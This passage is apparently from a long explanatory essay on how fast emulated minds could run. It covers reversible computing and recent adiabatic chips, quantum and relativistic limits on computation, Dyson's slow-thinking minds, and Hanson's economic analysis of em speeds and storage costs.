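The cheapest speed depends on the prices of hardware and energy. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, the cheapest speed would fall tenfold, and so would the cost per operation. The owner would buy more processors and run each more slowly. If energy became 100 times cheaper instead, the cheapest speed would rise tenfold. Cheaper hardware could therefore lead emulated minds to choose slower speeds.

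Thornton's two further losses, leakage and a fixed loss per cycle, fit into the formula. Leakage costs money for every second a processor is on, just as hardware does, so it adds to *p* and raises the cheapest speed. The fixed loss per cycle adds the same amount to the cost of every operation at any speed, so fast operation becomes less expensive relative to slow operation, but only because slow operation costs more than before.

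Hanson expected reversible designs to take over after about 2035, when the energy of a gate operation would fall to the Landauer limit. That date looks too early, since the forecast for 2033 is 0.8 femtojoules, almost 300,000 times the limit. But adiabatic circuits could be worth using well before gate energy falls to the limit, because they recover ordinary switching energy.

### Why large, dense machines gain most

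Frank (1999), in *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*, proved that reversibility makes computers less efficient if one counts only steps and memory, as traditional theory does. But Frank also showed that reversibility makes large enough machines more efficient once heat is included, because heat has to leave through a surface.

Earley gives the arithmetic for a ball-shaped machine of radius *r*. Its volume, and therefore the number of processors inside, grows as *r*³. Its surface, and therefore the heat it can shed, grows as *r*². A conventional machine gives off a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its total rate of computing can grow only as *r*². A reversible machine can fill its whole volume with working processors if it runs each one more slowly as it grows. The heat per processor must fall as 1/*r*. Since that heat is proportional to speed squared, the speed falls only as 1/√*r*,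 and the total rate grows as

*r*³ × *r*^(−1/2) = *r*^(5/2).

A machine 100 times wider has 10,000 times the surface and a million times the volume. A conventional design could do 10,000 times as much computing in total, while a reversible one could do 100,000 times as much, with each processor running at a tenth of its former speed. A signal would take 100 times as long to cross the machine, but each of the slower processors would complete only ten times as many steps in that time.

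Because reversible chips produce little heat, they need less space between them for cooling, so designers could also stack them closely and shorten the wires. At a given size, the shorter wires partly make up for the slower switching, especially in machines that spend most of their time moving data.

Hanson thinks engineers can cool very large machines without such a sharp slowdown. Pipes that branch into smaller and smaller ones can bring coolant close to every point in a city full of computers, and the share of the volume they take up grows only with the logarithm of the total volume. He still expects pipes to fill about half of such a city. Pipes delay the surface limit but can't remove it, because all the coolant has to enter and leave through the machine's outer surface.

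### What engineers have built

In the 1990s a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Frank joined as a doctoral student in 1995, built several reversible prototypes, including Tick, an early processor, and FlatTop, a chip made of many simple processors working in parallel. The group also designed Pendulum, a set of instructions for a more conventional reversible processor. In his thesis, Frank predicted real benefits for supercomputers in the fairly near future. But the chips did not save energy in practical use, and interest faded after 2000 while ordinary chips kept improving.

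*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen programmes have since made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis blames the power supply. A reversible chip needs about as much energy to flow through its circuits as a conventional one, and it saves energy only by recovering most of that energy. An inductor, usually a coil of wire, has to store the recovered energy between cycles. If the supply loses a tenth of the energy in every cycle, the chip cannot save more than 90%, however good its logic is.

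DeBenedictis proposes inductors made from thin superconducting films, which store energy in the motion of the charges and take up much less room. The inductors have to be kept cold. One layer of film would be enough for Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers and gives off at most 165 milliwatts of heat. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that gives off about a kilowatt, would need hundreds of layers.

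Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley founded with the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini in 2021, puts the power supply on the chip. The company's first test chip, Ice River, has a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. The resonator supplies a voltage that ramps up, holds steady and ramps down. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank, who now works at Vaire, says no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with this kind of on-board supply.

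Vaire measures its progress with an energy recovery factor, which Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. A conventional chip has a factor of 1. The share of energy recovered is

1 − 1/factor.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives two results for Ice River, which runs at 500 MHz. The factor was 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, which means the chip recovered 29% of the energy. For a plain array of capacitors, the factor was 1.77, a recovery of 44%. The array does no computing but still lost 56% of the energy, so the resonator and the wiring must account for most of the loss. This supports DeBenedictis's view that the power supply is the main obstacle. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* reports that simulations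 had predicted a recovery of 50%.

These savings are small compared with what other improvements could bring. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could still become about 200 times more efficient, while Ice River's adder is 1.4 times more efficient than a conventional circuit made the same way. Earley told Clarke that the engineers kept the first chip's logic simple so they could concentrate on the resonator. Vaire wants its second chip to compete on performance, power and area, and is aiming for 1 GHz. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

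In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described Vaire as a small company with seed funding whose chips were still meant to prove the concept. Vaire most recently announced, in September 2026, that Earley had appeared on MIT Technology Review's list of innovators under 35. Vaire says its staff believe that all computing will be reversible in 15 years. Frank estimated in 2020 that the world had spent tens of millions of dollars on reversible computing over several decades, and trillions on conventional computing.

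Design tools are also immature. Engineers mostly lay out adiabatic circuits by hand, and Thornton found no earlier program that could automatically convert an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one with saving energy as the main goal. Thornton's tool, released in August 2026, does this for eight kinds of adiabatic circuit. Thornton expects such circuits to suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, and thinks a general-purpose adiabatic processor is unlikely.

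### Many slow processors and one fast mind

Suppose engineers eventually solve these problems, and a reversible machine running a mind a million times faster than a person draws 10 megawatts, the same as Cannell's conventional one. If both machines are slowed down, the conventional machine's power falls in proportion to its speed, while the reversible machine's power falls with the square of its speed, provided leakage and the fixed losses are small enough to ignore.

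| Speedup | Conventional machine | Reversible machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 100,000 | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| 10,000 | 100 kW | 1 kW |
| 1,000 | 10 kW | 10 W |

At a thousand times human speed, the reversible machine would use less power than a brain. But the hardware is the same in every row, so the hardware cost of each subjective second would be a thousand times higher than at the top speed. The energy saving would be worthwhile only if hardware were cheap.

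An owner with cheap hardware might try to save energy without slowing the mind down by using 100 times as many processors, each at a hundredth of the speed. Each processor would draw a ten-thousandth of the power, so the whole machine would draw a hundredth. The mind would keep its full speed only if all its work could be divided among the processors. If 1% of the work had to happen in sequence, the mind would run at about half its former speed, by Amdahl's law. With 1,000 times as many processors at a thousandth of the speed, it would run at about 9% of its former speed.

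A better design would do the sequential 1% on a few fast processors and the rest on slow ones. With 100 times as many slow processors, the mind would keep its full speed and use about 2% of the original energy. Half of that would go to the sequential work, which has to run fast and so saves no energy. Even an unlimited number of slow processors could not bring the total below 1%.

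## The fastest and slowest computation that physics allows

Reversible computing avoids most of the heat that erasing information would release, but other laws of physics still limit how fast a computer can run. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most computing that a kilogram of matter could do. At the other extreme, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether a mind could think forever by slowing down as the universe cools.

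### Energy sets a maximum rate

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. Two states of a system are distinct if a measurement can always tell them apart, and a computer has to move between distinct states to compute. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that getting from one state to a distinct one takes a time of at least

*t* = *h*/4*E*,

where *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and *E* is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. A system can therefore make at most 4*E*/*h* such changes per second. It can reach that rate only by flipping back and forth between two states. A system that passes through a long series of different states makes at most half as many changes, or about 3 × 10³³ per second for each joule.

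The proof treats a quantum state as a sum of parts with different energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time *t* and the original state is a complex number *S*, which starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two are distinct. Margolus and Levitin showed that

Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*.

When *S* is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0, so 4*Et*/*h* must be at least 1.

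Earlier results had used the spread of the energies instead of their average. The spread can be large even when the average is small, so those results did not rule out very fast changes in a system with little energy. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the limit based on the spread with the one based on the average. They proved that a system can reach the combined limit exactly only if the spread equals the average, though other systems can come arbitrarily close.

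The energy must be present but doesn't have to turn into heat, so a reversible computer can reuse it. A logic gate that switches in 3 picoseconds, as on today's chips, must contain at least 5.5 × 10⁻²³ joules. That is about a fiftieth of the Landauer limit at room temperature, and 14 million times less than the 0.8 femtojoules that the industry forecasts for an ordinary bit in 2033.

### A kilogram of matter at full speed

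Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, imagines an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that puts all its energy into computing. By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the maximum rate is

4 × (9.0 × 10¹⁶) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Ordinary computers are far slower than this, partly because nearly all their energy is in the mass of their particles and unavailable for computing. The ultimate laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvins. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang. The laptop could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, and each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second.

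Even a reversible machine has to correct errors, which means erasing information. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat if more than one operation in 10 billion went wrong. At that error rate it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's output. The heat from correcting errors would therefore probably force the machine to run well below its maximum speed.

A kilogram of ordinary matter would be easier to control. It could hold about 10²⁵ bits, one on each atomic nucleus. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

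### Why so many operations don't make one fast mind

The total number of operations stays the same however a designer divides the energy among gates. If a thousand gates share it equally, each runs a thousandth as fast as a single gate with all the energy would. The theorem therefore limits how many operations a machine can do in total, but doesn't show how fast it could run one mind.

The speed of light gives a much lower limit. Light takes about 0.33 nanoseconds to cross 10 centimetres, roughly the width of the laptop, and each bit can flip about 8 billion times in that time. Nearly all the operations must therefore happen in parallel, without information from the far side of the machine. If every step needed information from the whole machine, the laptop could complete only 3 billion steps a second. A brain performs about 200 steps a second, so a mind spread through the whole litre would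 run about 15 million times faster than a person.

A mind confined to a smaller part of the laptop could run faster. The synapse strengths in Izhikevich's brain simulation would have filled 10,000 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁶ bits. The laptop could store that many bits in a cube 1.6 micrometres wide. Light crosses such a cube in 5 femtoseconds (5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), which would allow a speedup of about a trillion times.

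In ordinary matter, with one bit per nucleus, the same memory would fill a cube 0.2 millimetres wide, and signal delay would allow a speedup of about 7 billion. But if the mind used 20 joules per subjective second, as a brain does, the cube would give off about 150 gigawatts at that speed, so heat would limit the mind to a far lower speed than signal delay would.

Lloyd measures how parallel a machine is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time a bit takes to flip. For the laptop, this ratio is about 10¹⁰. Squeezing the same energy into less space shortens the distance signals travel. It also leaves fewer bits to share the energy, so each bit flips faster. The crossing time falls slightly more than the flip time, so the machine becomes more serial. By Lloyd's formulas, a laptop a tenth as wide would have a tenth of the crossing time and about 18% of the flip time, so the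 ratio would fall only by a factor of 1.8.

A one-kilogram computer can be compressed until it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. It could then store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, but it would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A signal could travel around the black hole in about the time one bit takes to flip, so Lloyd calls its computation entirely serial. Physicists can't tell whether a black hole can compute at all without a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have. The black hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

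### Computers the size of planets

A designer could instead build an enormous computer that thinks slowly as a whole. *The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) examines the physical limits on such machines, which enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. One design, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of diamond-like material that computes mainly with reversible circuits. Communication links fill more than 99.9% of its volume, even though only 1% of them cover long distances.

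Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* shows how size limits speed. If a signal has to cross a ball of radius *R* in every cycle, each cycle must last at least 2*R*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. A machine with nanosecond cycles can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. One with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, about the size of the Earth, could complete at most 25 cycles a second. A mind that used the whole machine at every step would think at about an eighth of human speed.

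Small regions of the machine could still work quickly and exchange results more slowly. The outside world might then seem frozen to each mind in a society organised this way, but move at a convenient speed for the society as a whole.

Heat is another reason for a large machine to run slowly. A ball that cools only by radiating heat would melt if its surface got much hotter than 3,600 kelvins. If it gave off as much heat per unit of volume as a human brain, its radius could be at most 2 kilometres. For circuits made of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons, the post gives a maximum radius of 470 metres at full speed. Running reversible circuits at 3% of that speed would cut their heat a thousandfold and allow a radius of 470 kilometres. The larger machine would have a billion times the volume, so even at 3% of the speed it would do about 30 million times as much computing.

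### Dyson's slow mind

In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could last forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a mind depends on how its parts are arranged rather than what they are made of. Under his "biological scaling hypothesis", if a living creature were copied with every energy reduced by some factor, in surroundings colder by the same factor, the copy would be alive and have the same experiences, but everything in it would happen slower by that factor.

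Quantum mechanics makes the hypothesis plausible, because a system's energies set the pace at which it changes. Dyson acknowledged that no experiment could test it. The hypothesis doesn't apply to cooling an existing animal. A chilled lizard, for example, slows down much more sharply than the hypothesis implies, because its body isn't adapted to the cold.

If the hypothesis is true, a mind's speed is proportional to its temperature *T*, and its total subjective time is

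*u* = *f* ∫ *T* d*t*.

Dyson set *f* at 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that a mind at 300 kelvins has one moment of consciousness per second. The power it needs is

*kfQT*²,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *Q* measures the entropy, or disorder, that the mind produces in each moment. One factor of *T* is there because getting rid of entropy takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the other because a colder mind thinks more slowly.

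Dyson estimated *Q* at 10²³ bits for a person, based on the 200 watts that a whole human body gives off. The table applies the hypothesis to such a person at 300 kelvins (about room temperature) and at 3 kelvins (close to the present temperature of deep space).

| | 300 kelvins | 3 kelvins |
|---|---|---|
| Least heat from erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J |
| Speedup | 1 | 0.01 |
| Power | 200 W | 0.02 W |
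| Energy per subjective second | 200 J | 2 J |
| Black surface needed to radiate the heat | 0.4 m² | 4,400 m² |

The colder mind does 100 times as much thinking per joule, but it needs 10,000 times as much surface area to shed its heat, even if it absorbs no outside radiation.

To get this saving, the mind has to be somewhere already cold, because even an ideal refrigerator in a warm room would use as much energy as the cold saved.

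### Thinking for ever

Cooling further would keep reducing the energy needed per thought, but only down to some temperature would the mind be able to get rid of its heat. Dyson showed that the most power a fixed number of electrons can radiate falls as *T*³, whereas the heat the mind produces falls only as *T*². A mind that relied on cooling alone would therefore always need some minimum power and would eventually run out of energy.

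Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking in bursts and still radiating heat while it slept. In one example, the mind's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. The average rate of subjective time is proportional to their product, *t*^(−3/4), so total subjective time grows without limit, as *t*^(1/4). Average power falls as *t*^(−9/8), which is fast enough to keep the total energy finite.

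By this method, a society as complex as the human species could last forever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the sun gives off in a few hours. But by the time the universe was 10,000 times its present age, the society would think at a thousandth of its original speed.

The calculation assumes that the universe can cool without limit. By the late 1990s, observations suggested that its expansion was accelerating. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, considered a universe in which the constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration. Such a universe never cools below a certain temperature. A mind could get colder only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Each subjective second would therefore require a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite amount of thought.

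Krauss and Starkman thought Dyson's plan would fail in any expanding universe. The sleeping mind would need an alarm clock, which would use energy and eventually break. A mind with finite memory would also have to erase old thoughts to make room for new ones, and a finite system has too few states for an infinite number of computations.

Others disputed this broader claim. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that the core of the argument still holds if minds are analog rather than digital. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* found that life could last indefinitely if something other than a constant energy of empty space is causing the universe's expansion to accelerate.

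The minimum temperature would be about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. Under the scaling hypothesis, a mind that cold would need about 4 × 10²⁴ years for one subjective second. If matter decayed after 10³⁴ years, which is near the low end of current estimates, the mind would have time for only about 90 years of thought.

### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that advanced civilizations might be sleeping until the universe cools, which could explain why we see no aliens. The paper calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a civilization that slept for about 1.4 trillion years, until the universe had cooled almost as far as it can, could erase up to 10³⁰ times as many bits with each joule and would not experience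 the wait.

The full gain would be hard to achieve, because a civilization's own heat would keep it warmer than the space around it. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilization that fills a cluster of galaxies 326 million light years across and uses a total of 1 watt. It would stay at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvins and could erase 4 × 10³³ bits per second, but a message would take 326 million years to cross it. Using the same energy 10,000 times more slowly would lower the temperature further, but would allow only ten times as many erasures in total.

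Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that waiting gains nothing yet, because at present the entropy from erased bits could go into ordinary matter, much of which is far from equilibrium. They pointed out that the hypothesis assumes this entropy must go into the background radiation that fills space.

An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can supply the energy to erase bits and put the entropy into the cold object. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits the engine can erase depends on how much more entropy the two objects can absorb, not on the temperature of space.

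According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization therefore loses nothing by computing now, as long as it keeps the entropy in matter it controls. Waiting would help only after it had taken over all the matter it could reach and brought it to one temperature. They note that their model leaves out some features of the real background radiation, such as its falling density, and that these could undermine both sides' conclusions. A joule of stored work can still erase 100 times as many bits at 3 kelvins as at 300, but a civilization can already get that gain in deep space.

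### How far these limits are from real machines

These results rule out almost nothing that an engineer might try, but they imply that a finite amount of energy can't run a mind infinitely fast. Nor can it keep a mind thinking forever if the energy of empty space is constant.

If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and each FLOP takes 10,000 elementary operations, a mind a million times faster than a person would perform 10²⁵ elementary operations per second. The Margolus-Levitin theorem requires the machine to contain only about 2 billionths of a joule of energy, but on Cannell's estimate it would use 10 million joules every second. The speed of light matters much more in practice than the theorem, since it limits a machine only a few metres across when the mind runs a million times faster than a person.

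The limits on how slowly a mind can run are just as far from practical speeds. A mind on Earth gives off its heat at around 300 kelvins, so the final temperature of the universe doesn't affect it. Physics allows it to run at a millionth of human speed, at which one subjective second would take about 12 days. However slowly it ran, its owner would have to pay for the memory that stores it.

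## Hanson's economy of emulated minds and the speeds it would choose

Physics allows digital minds to run at a huge range of speeds, so an owner's choice would depend mostly on what each speed costs and what it is good for. The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest attempt to work this out. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future economy in which emulations, or ems, do most jobs because they are cheaper than people. Firms can copy a skilled em without limit, so competition pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. Few ems could afford to run wastefully fast. Hanson names ems by their speed: a kilo-em runs 1,000 times faster than a person, a mega-em a million times faster, and a milli-em 1,000 times slower.

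### The top cheap speed

Hanson assumes that an em's cost is nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because a brain works largely in parallel. Each subjective second therefore costs about the same anywhere in that range. In *Scales*, a chapter of the book, Hanson estimates the upper end of the range, the top cheap speed, in two ways.

One estimate of an em's maximum speed compares how fast signals travel in brains and in electronics. Axons carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second, which is about 1 million to 300 million times faster. If an em's hardware is the size of a brain and only signal delay limits it, this ratio is the largest possible speedup. For a faithful emulation, the limit is the lower figure, because even its fastest signals must arrive on time. Hardware half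 as wide would double the limit.

The other estimate compares how long a brain and a computer take to determine whether a neuron should fire. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds, more than 10 billion times faster. Hanson supposes that a parallel program could compute one firing in 10,000 of these cycles, or 15 nanoseconds. He thinks this is plausible because quite complex parallel programs can finish in that many cycles. At that speed, the em would run about 1.3 million times faster than a person (20 milliseconds / 15 nanoseconds).

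This second estimate assumes much faster hardware than it seems to, because a processor's clock cycle is far longer than the time one circuit element takes to switch. At 5.5 GHz, 10,000 cycles take 1.8 microseconds, and the em would run only 11,000 times faster than a person. To run a million times faster at that clock rate, the program would have to compute each firing in 110 cycles. The record simulation of a square millimetre of cortex uses about 1.6 million cycles for every 20 milliseconds of simulated activity. Hanson says the estimate of a million holds only if energy and cooling are cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. Otherwise the top cheap speed is lower.

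Above the top cheap speed, raising an em's speed by 1% raises its cost by more than 1%. (For the language models now sold at several speeds, the figure is roughly 1.8%.) Hanson expects this premium to grow without limit as the em approaches the fastest possible speed, which he puts at perhaps a billion times human speed. At that speed, the hardware would have 20 picoseconds to simulate what a neuron does in 20 milliseconds, enough for 13 of the fastest switches to operate in sequence. A signal that takes 5 milliseconds to cross a real brain would have to cross the hardware in 5 picoseconds, so the hardware could be no more than three quarters of a millimetre wide.

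If cost is proportional to speed, running ems faster doesn't make thought cheaper. A million mega-ems would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed, so Hanson doesn't expect fast ems to speed up economic growth much by themselves. He does expect the em economy to double every few weeks, but mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines.

### The slowest speed worth paying for

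An em costs money even when it isn't thinking, because its owner has to store it. Let *m* be the cost of storing an em for one calendar second and *c* the cost of computing one subjective second. An em running at speed *s* then costs *m* + *cs* per calendar second. Dividing by *s* gives the cost per subjective second:

*m*/*s* + *c*.

At high speeds the storage term is negligible. As the em slows down it grows, and at

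*s* = *m*/*c*

the owner spends as much on storage as on computing. Hanson calls this the base speed. An owner who slows the em much further saves almost nothing.

| Speed (base speed = 1) | Cost per calendar second (storage = 1) | Saved by halving the speed | Cost per subjective second (computing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 50% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 11 | 45% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5% | 11 |
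| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 101 |

Hanson got the numbers for this calculation from Katja Grace of AI Impacts shortly before he finished the book. His post *The Ghosts Of Em* puts the base speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. At the middle estimate, one subjective second takes about 320 years. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) calculates that an em running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Grace gives a thousand years for the fastest base speed, but a millionth of the universe's age of 13.8 billion years is nearly 14,000 years.

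Retired ems have the most reason to run this slowly. Hanson thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. Slow retirement would be very cheap but also risky, because a slow em depends on the civilisation around it surviving. Hanson's rough guess is that the em era would last only a year or two, and an em at a millionth of human speed would experience about a minute of that.

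Hanson's range of 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶ of human speed rests on prices from 2015. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) puts the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes. Disks cost $30 per terabyte, so storing a brain would cost 0.7 to 7 cents an hour if the disks lasted five years. The computation would cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour, because estimates of how much the brain does differ widely. Dividing the lowest storage cost by the highest computation cost gives 10⁻¹⁴, Hanson's lowest figure. Dividing the highest storage cost by the lowest computation cost gives about a thirtieth of human speed, far above his highest.

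AI Impacts also priced computers by how fast they pass data between their parts, which is often the bottleneck in simulating a brain. On that basis, its *Cost of human-level information storage* finds that storage would cost between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth as much as computing. That whole range is well above Hanson's middle estimate, the midpoint of his own range on a logarithmic scale.

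The calculation can be redone with H100 chips at $2 an hour. The table keeps the 2015 disk price of $30 per terabyte because AI Impacts noted that disk prices had hardly changed since 2011.

| Computing needed | Computing cost per subjective hour | Storage needed | Storage cost per hour | Base speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 | $2 | 10–100 terabytes | $0.007–$0.07 | 1/300 to 1/30 |
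| Emulation on 20,000 H100s | $8,000 | 1–3 petabytes | $0.70–$2 | 1/12,000 to 1/4,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP per second | $20 billion | 1–3 petabytes | $0.70–$2 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ |

The middle row is the most useful because it describes a particular machine. Its base speed is about a ten-thousandth of human speed, a hundred times the top of Hanson's range. The first row ignores the cost of moving data, so it understates the cost of computing. The last row uses the upper end of what the workshop attendees expected an emulation to need, and a model that detailed would surely need more storage too.

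Disk prices matter little compared with this uncertainty, because doubling them only doubles the base speed. The amount of storage could matter more. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a Salk Institute estimate that the brain can store about 1,000 terabytes. With that much storage, the base speed in the first row would be a third of human speed.

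Hanson hoped that the ratio between the two costs would stay the same, as it apparently had for four decades. The long-run trends from AI Impacts are close, with computing becoming ten times cheaper every 4 years and storage every 4.6, but even that difference would raise the base speed twentyfold in 40 years. The gap has probably been wider recently. At 2015 prices, hardware for 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost $3 million, but an H100 did the same for $30,000 in 2023. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, memory has been getting more expensive because AI companies want so much of it.

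A very low base speed also requires the em to spend most of its time on disk. To average a ten-thousandth of human speed, the emulation on 20,000 H100s would run for less than two seconds a day, and other ems would use the chips for the rest. Each switch between ems would mean moving a petabyte or more on and off the chips, and Hanson's formula leaves out the cost of these transfers. If the em stayed in the chips' own memory instead, it would cost $40,000 an hour at any speed up to five times a person's, so its base speed would in effect be 5.

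### What an em would use speed for

A subjective second costs about the same at any speed between the base speed and the top cheap speed, so the choice of speed depends on what an em does and whom it works with.

An em that controls a machine or a robotic body has to react about as quickly as the parts it controls can move. Thinking faster than that would mostly waste money. People's reaction times suit their limbs, which take a fraction of a second to swing or vibrate. Smaller limbs vibrate faster, so a faster em suits a smaller body. The natural body for a kilo-em is about a millimetre tall. At that size, gravity would feel weaker and wind stronger.

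Deadlines are a reason to run ems faster. If the economy doubles every three weeks, a project that takes five subjective years would finish far too late at human speed, but a team of kilo-ems could finish it in under two days. Firms competing to finish first have the same reason to pay for speed, provided the work doesn't have to wait for something slower, such as an experiment. In a negotiation, a faster em has more time to think between replies, so each side gains by running faster than the other.

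Speed can also replace coordination. Two ems with related jobs have to keep each other informed, whereas one em running twice as fast could do both jobs. That em would lose time switching between them and would probably be less skilled at each. Hanson thinks the gain would often be worth the loss in management and software design, where the parts of a job affect one another closely. For example, one very fast em might write a whole large program.

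Hanson illustrates management with a firm of 256 workers in teams of four. It needs 64 bosses for the teams, 16 bosses above them, 4 above those and one at the top. A single em running 21 times faster could replace the 21 bosses in the upper three levels, at the same cost if cost is proportional to speed. That em could meet all 64 team bosses directly, so no information would be lost passing between the upper levels.

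Ems might run even faster during their time off. A kilo-em that slept for eight subjective hours would be away from its work for 29 seconds, or less than 4 seconds if it slept at eight times its working speed.

Ems that often talk to one another have a reason to run at the same speed. Hanson expects speeds to cluster around a few standard values, each about eight times the one below. An em could still talk to a faster one by moving temporarily to faster hardware. He expects the standard speeds to become social classes, with faster ems ranking higher because they tend to be richer, hear news first and hold senior jobs.

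### Why about a thousand

In the chapter *Variations*, Hanson estimates that the first ems would run near human speed but that most would soon run at roughly 1,000 times human speed, between 250 and 4,000 times. One of his considerations favors speeds at least that high, and another favors speeds no higher.

Distance sets the upper limit on the speed ems would choose. A virtual meeting feels natural if the delay is shorter than the participants' reaction time. If their reaction time is a tenth of a subjective second, a kilo-em needs an answer within a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so allowing for the round trip, two kilo-ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart, which is Hanson's figure. Ems running at kilo-em speed or slower can meet anyone in their city without moving their hardware.

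Careers give ems a reason not to run too slowly. If an economy doubles every three weeks, jobs change quickly, and a slow em's skills go out of date before it has used them for long. A kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times as fast as a human, experiences about 58 subjective years during each doubling, enough for a whole career.

| Speed | Natural body height | Farthest partner for an easy meeting | Subjective time per three-week doubling |
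|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 m | 15,000 km | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 1.7 cm | 150 km | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1.7 mm | 15 km | 58 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 mm | 15 m | 58,000 years |

The estimate's accuracy depends on these inputs, and a factor of four seems too narrow a margin of error. If the economy doubled once a year, an em at 58 times human speed would fit a full career into each doubling. Distance would limit speeds more in larger cities, and Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly during the em era as cities grow.

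The engineer Keith Henson expected far higher speeds. Hanson's post *Henson On Ems* quotes Henson's argument that intelligence is sexually attractive and that thinking fast is part of seeming intelligent. Each person would therefore want to think faster than the others, and everyone would end up at the physical limit, perhaps a million times human speed. Henson allowed a delay of two subjective seconds in conversation, which at that speed requires everyone to be within 300 metres of one another. A sphere 300 metres wide could hold about 28 million minds on its surface, each in a 10-centimetre cube. Henson proposed sinking the sphere in the deep ocean to cool it.

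Hanson replied that ems don't reproduce through sex, so competition would favour ems that spent little on it. Most people can't afford to spend like billionaires to attract partners, and running a million times faster should cost a million times as much. He also doubted that conversation sets the size of a culture, since people shared cultures when messages took weeks to arrive. Henson's figures understate the power the proposal would need. At 20 kilowatts, each mind would use a thousandth of a brain's energy per thought. At Cannell's 10 megawatts per mind, the sphere would need 280 terawatts, more than 50 times the world's power production.

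### Why anyone would run below the top cheap speed

If a subjective second costs the same at every speed up to a million times human speed, it isn't obvious why most ems would run at only a thousand times. For example, Hanson's firm could replace 256 workers and 64 team bosses at human speed with 16 workers and 4 team bosses at 16 times human speed. They would do the same work in the same time, and the firm would have fewer people to coordinate and 21 minds to store instead of 321.

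Saving on storage is a weak argument for running fewer, faster ems. If the base speed is a ten-thousandth of human speed, storage adds 0.01% to the cost of an em at human speed, and far less at Hanson's middle estimate. The saving would matter only on hardware like the 20,000 H100s, if ems had to stay in the chips' memory. In that case, moving work from many slow ems to a few running at five times human speed would cut the cost of the work by 80%.

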